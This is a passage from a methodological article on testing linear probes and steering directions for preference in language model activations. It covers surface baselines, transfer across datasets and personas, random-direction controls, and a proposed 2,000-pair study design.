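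The surface baseline should be tested on the same transfer, because the two datasets can also share crude cues. *Linear Probes Transfer* does this by training its probes and text classifiers on the same 450 prompts from XSTest, a safety test set, and testing all of them on 2,474 prompts from other sources. UltraFeedback and Nectar both use GPT-4 as a judge, so a probe that detects GPT-4's stylistic preferences could transfer between them without detecting quality more generally.

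A probe's failure to transfer between different standards does not show that its direction is a dataset artifact. A direction for harmlessness may fail on pairs judged by helpfulness even if both qualities are real and linear. A low cosine between two probes' directions is also a poor test of whether they measure different things. Gilg and colleagues trained separate probes for seven personas, which are characters that a prompt tells the model to play. The directions had an average cosine of 0.09, but a probe trained on one persona still made predictions for other personas that correlated with their preferences at about 0.44 on average. Two directions can give similar scores if they differ mainly in dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

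### Comparison with a nonlinear probe

If preference is linear in the activations, a small neural network should do no better than a linear probe. If the network did clearly better, as Kirin found on HH-RLHF, that would mean a single weighted sum misses some information about preference. A tie supports linearity only if the pairs are hard enough to leave both probes room to improve.

A poorly trained network can also tie with the linear probe. With few pairs, the network may memorise the training set and fail on new pairs, even if preference has a nonlinear structure. Training both probes on increasing amounts of data helps to reveal this, because the network's accuracy will keep rising after the linear probe's levels off.

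Li and Subramani compare selectivity as well as accuracy. In most layers, their networks identified words' base forms slightly more accurately than the linear probes did, but they were less selective because they gained more on the random labels than on the real ones. Some of the networks' higher accuracy may therefore come from memorisation. Selectivity has the weakness described above, since a representation can contain the information that makes random labels learnable.

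### Steering against random directions

To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, the researcher steers along it and compares the change in behaviour with the change from steering along random directions. If random directions change the behaviour as much, the steering may just be disrupting the model. A much larger effect from the probe's direction is evidence that the model uses something along it.

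This comparison needs more than one random direction, because a single random direction can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events, and its random direction reduced such events by 6.58 points at one strength and 7.81 at a higher one. The intended effect was much larger. At the higher strength, steering along the probe's direction raised social events by 33.88 points relative to the random direction, and steering against it lowered them by 24.88.

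*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering direction with 960 alternatives. The direction came from contrast pairs meant to reduce Qwen3-14B's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so the researchers adjusted the vectors until they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The original direction had an average effect of 4.23 on their scale.

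| Alternative directions, 320 of each | Cosine with the original above 0.5 | Effect at the 95th percentile | Directions with a larger effect than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Average of difference vectors with random signs | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

Ordinary random directions are a weak comparison because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the original direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Randomly flipping the signs of the difference vectors gives a closer comparison, because it keeps the vectors and removes only the consistent labels. But many of the resulting directions still resemble the original, and all four that outperformed it had cos 
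similarities above 0.80 with it. If the original doesn't stand out from this group, that is therefore not strong evidence that it has no specific effect.

The random-sign test fails on a dataset with a strong one-sided template. If the template makes all the difference vectors nearly identical, every random-sign average points in almost the original direction or its reverse. Their average effect can then be close to zero because the opposite effects cancel. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, compared with almost zero for random, label-shuffled and disruption-matched directions. The spread of the label-shuffled effects, and the cosines of those directions with the original, matter more than the average label-shuffled effect.

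Successful steering also does not show what a direction means. A direction learned from "helpful assistant" against "harmful assistant" could change the model's behaviour greatly even if it had little to do with the quality of a response. Failed steering is ambiguous too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that in the datasets that steered worst, the individual difference vectors were on average more than four times as long as their mean, because they largely cancelled out. A preference that combines several qualities could produce the same pattern.

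### A direction for a model's own preferences

The study by Gilg and colleagues is the strongest evidence here for a real and fairly simple preference direction. It measures the model's own preferences rather than people's, but it avoids the two main faults in preference data, easy pairs and repeated templates. Its labels are graded utilities rather than good or bad. According to an earlier post about the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the researchers made about 15 comparisons per task and favoured pairs with similar estimated utilities. The probe is applied to one task at a time, so no template separates preferred tasks from the rest.

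In the post, predicted and actual utilities correlate at 0.86 on new tasks and 0.82 on new topics, close to the paper's final figures for Gemma, given earlier. The paper's figures for a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, are 0.943 and 0.872. A probe on a small text encoder reached only 0.35 on new topics in the post. The paper's baseline is a much stronger encoder, but the probes still beat it on both models, by a wider margin on new topics than on new tasks.

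The figures for new topics pool predictions from all the topics, so they reflect both how well the probe predicts each topic's average and how well it ranks tasks within a topic. If 70% of the variation in utility were between topics, a probe that predicted each topic's average perfectly but could not rank tasks within a topic would still reach a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84. Other results suggest that the probe can make finer distinctions. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest had the largest predicted change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

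Prompts that changed the model's preferences also changed the probe's predictions. Under Gemma's default persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones. Under an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. The text encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01 but did not reverse. A fixed description of the task cannot explain this result. The reversal occurred only on Gemma, when the probe read the end of a prewritten reply. In the other combinations of model and position, the gap shrank without reversing.

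Some claims have changed between versions. Steering moved choices by about 17 points on borderline pairs in the post, compared with nearly the full range in the paper, which steered a different layer more strongly. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, so the larger effect is exploratory. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at −0.16 in the post and 0.243 in the paper. The abstract in the conference listing for Gilg and colleagues describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the later paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

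| Test | Result in the persona-preference study |
|---|---|
| Surface baseline | Passed, against text encoders |
| New topics | Passed on both models |
| New task sources | Partly passed: leaving out one source at a time gave directions with cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original |
| Transfer to other personas | Passed when a prompt set the persona; failed for a persona trained into Qwen (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05) |
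| Steering against a random direction | Passed on Gemma; no similar effect on Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs |
| Random-label control task | Not reported |
| Easy and hard pairs separately | Not reported |
| Nonlinear probe | Not run |

The post's 77% accuracy at predicting which of two tasks the model would choose is an average over all pairs, with no split by difficulty. Adding that split would need no new data, because the fitted utilities already give the margin between the two tasks in each pair.

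Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the direction is unique. A second direction at right angles to it predicted preferences under other personas almost as well (median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original). Removing the original direction from the activations left 98–99% of choices unchanged, so the model does not need it to choose. But removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices. This is strange because a random direction in 5,376 dimensions should carry only about 0.02% of an activation's squared length on average. The removal experiment is hard to interpret without an explanation for this control result.

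### A worked design with 2,000 pairs

A study of preference directions could combine these tests. For each of 1,000 prompts on ten topics, the researcher samples several answers from one model and selects a good one, a slightly worse one and a much worse one. The good answer forms a narrow-margin pair with the second and a wide-margin pair with the third, so both sets of 1,000 pairs share the same prompts, model and good answers. Five annotators choose the better answer in each pair, and five others rate the margin. The researcher keeps only prompts on which nearly all annotators agree about the better answer in both pairs.

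The prompts fall equally into five template families: plain questions, continuing chats, emails, exam questions and requests about a document. Each family has several wordings, and both answers in a pair always use the same one. Any remaining cue, such as bullet points, appears in the better answer in half of the pairs and in the worse answer in the other half.

| | Pairs in each of five families | Total |
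|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 200 | 1,000 |
| Narrow margin | 200 | 1,000 |

The researcher trains on four families and tests on the fifth, in rotation, so every pair serves once as a test pair. The researcher chooses the layer and other settings using only the training families. With 1,000 narrow-margin test pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. A second rotation holds out topics, and a third holds out the models that wrote the answers.

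In each rotation, the researcher trains one probe on the 800 wide-margin pairs and another on the 800 narrow-margin pairs. By the earlier formula, 800 narrow-margin pairs are too few to train a reliable probe in 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the data to 50 principal components, computed without labels, raises the cosine for m/s = 0.5 from 0.22 to 0.89 if those components keep the preference signal. The expected accuracy on narrow margins is then 67%. The researcher can check whether the reduction loses much of the signal by comparing probes trained on wide-margin pairs with and without it.

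The researcher compares the linear probe with the best of several surface baselines, a text encoder, a small neural network that scores each answer separately, and probes refitted to shuffled labels. If the linear probe is right and a baseline wrong, or the reverse, on 30% of the narrow-margin pairs, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±3.4 points. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as a tie, for example an interval that lies entirely within ±5 points. The last test is to steer the model along the probe's direction and along several hundred random directions that disrupt the model about as much, and to report the cosines between the random directions and the probe's.

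| Result on held-out families | Conclusion it would license |
|---|---|
| A surface baseline ties with the probe at both margins | Crude cues are enough for these pairs, and the scores do not show how the model represents preference |
| The probe does well on familiar families but scores near 50% on new ones | The direction depends on the templates |
| The probe does well only when a balanced cue favours the better answer | The probe relies mainly on that cue |
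| Every probe does well on wide margins and scores near 50% on narrow ones | These probes can read clear differences in quality, and how the model represents close ones remains unknown |
| The narrow-trained probe beats the wide-trained one on narrow margins | Easy pairs teach a different direction, so they cannot stand in for hard ones |
| The neural network beats both linear probes on narrow margins | A single linear score misses part of the preference information |
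| Both linear probes and the network tie on narrow margins and beat the baselines | One linear direction can rank both easy and hard pairs of this kind |
| As in the row above, and new probes score near 50% after removal of that direction | The linearly readable preference information is close to one-dimensional in these data |
| One linear direction ranks both kinds of pair, and steering along it beats the matched random directions | The model's choices respond to that direction, though other directions may also matter |
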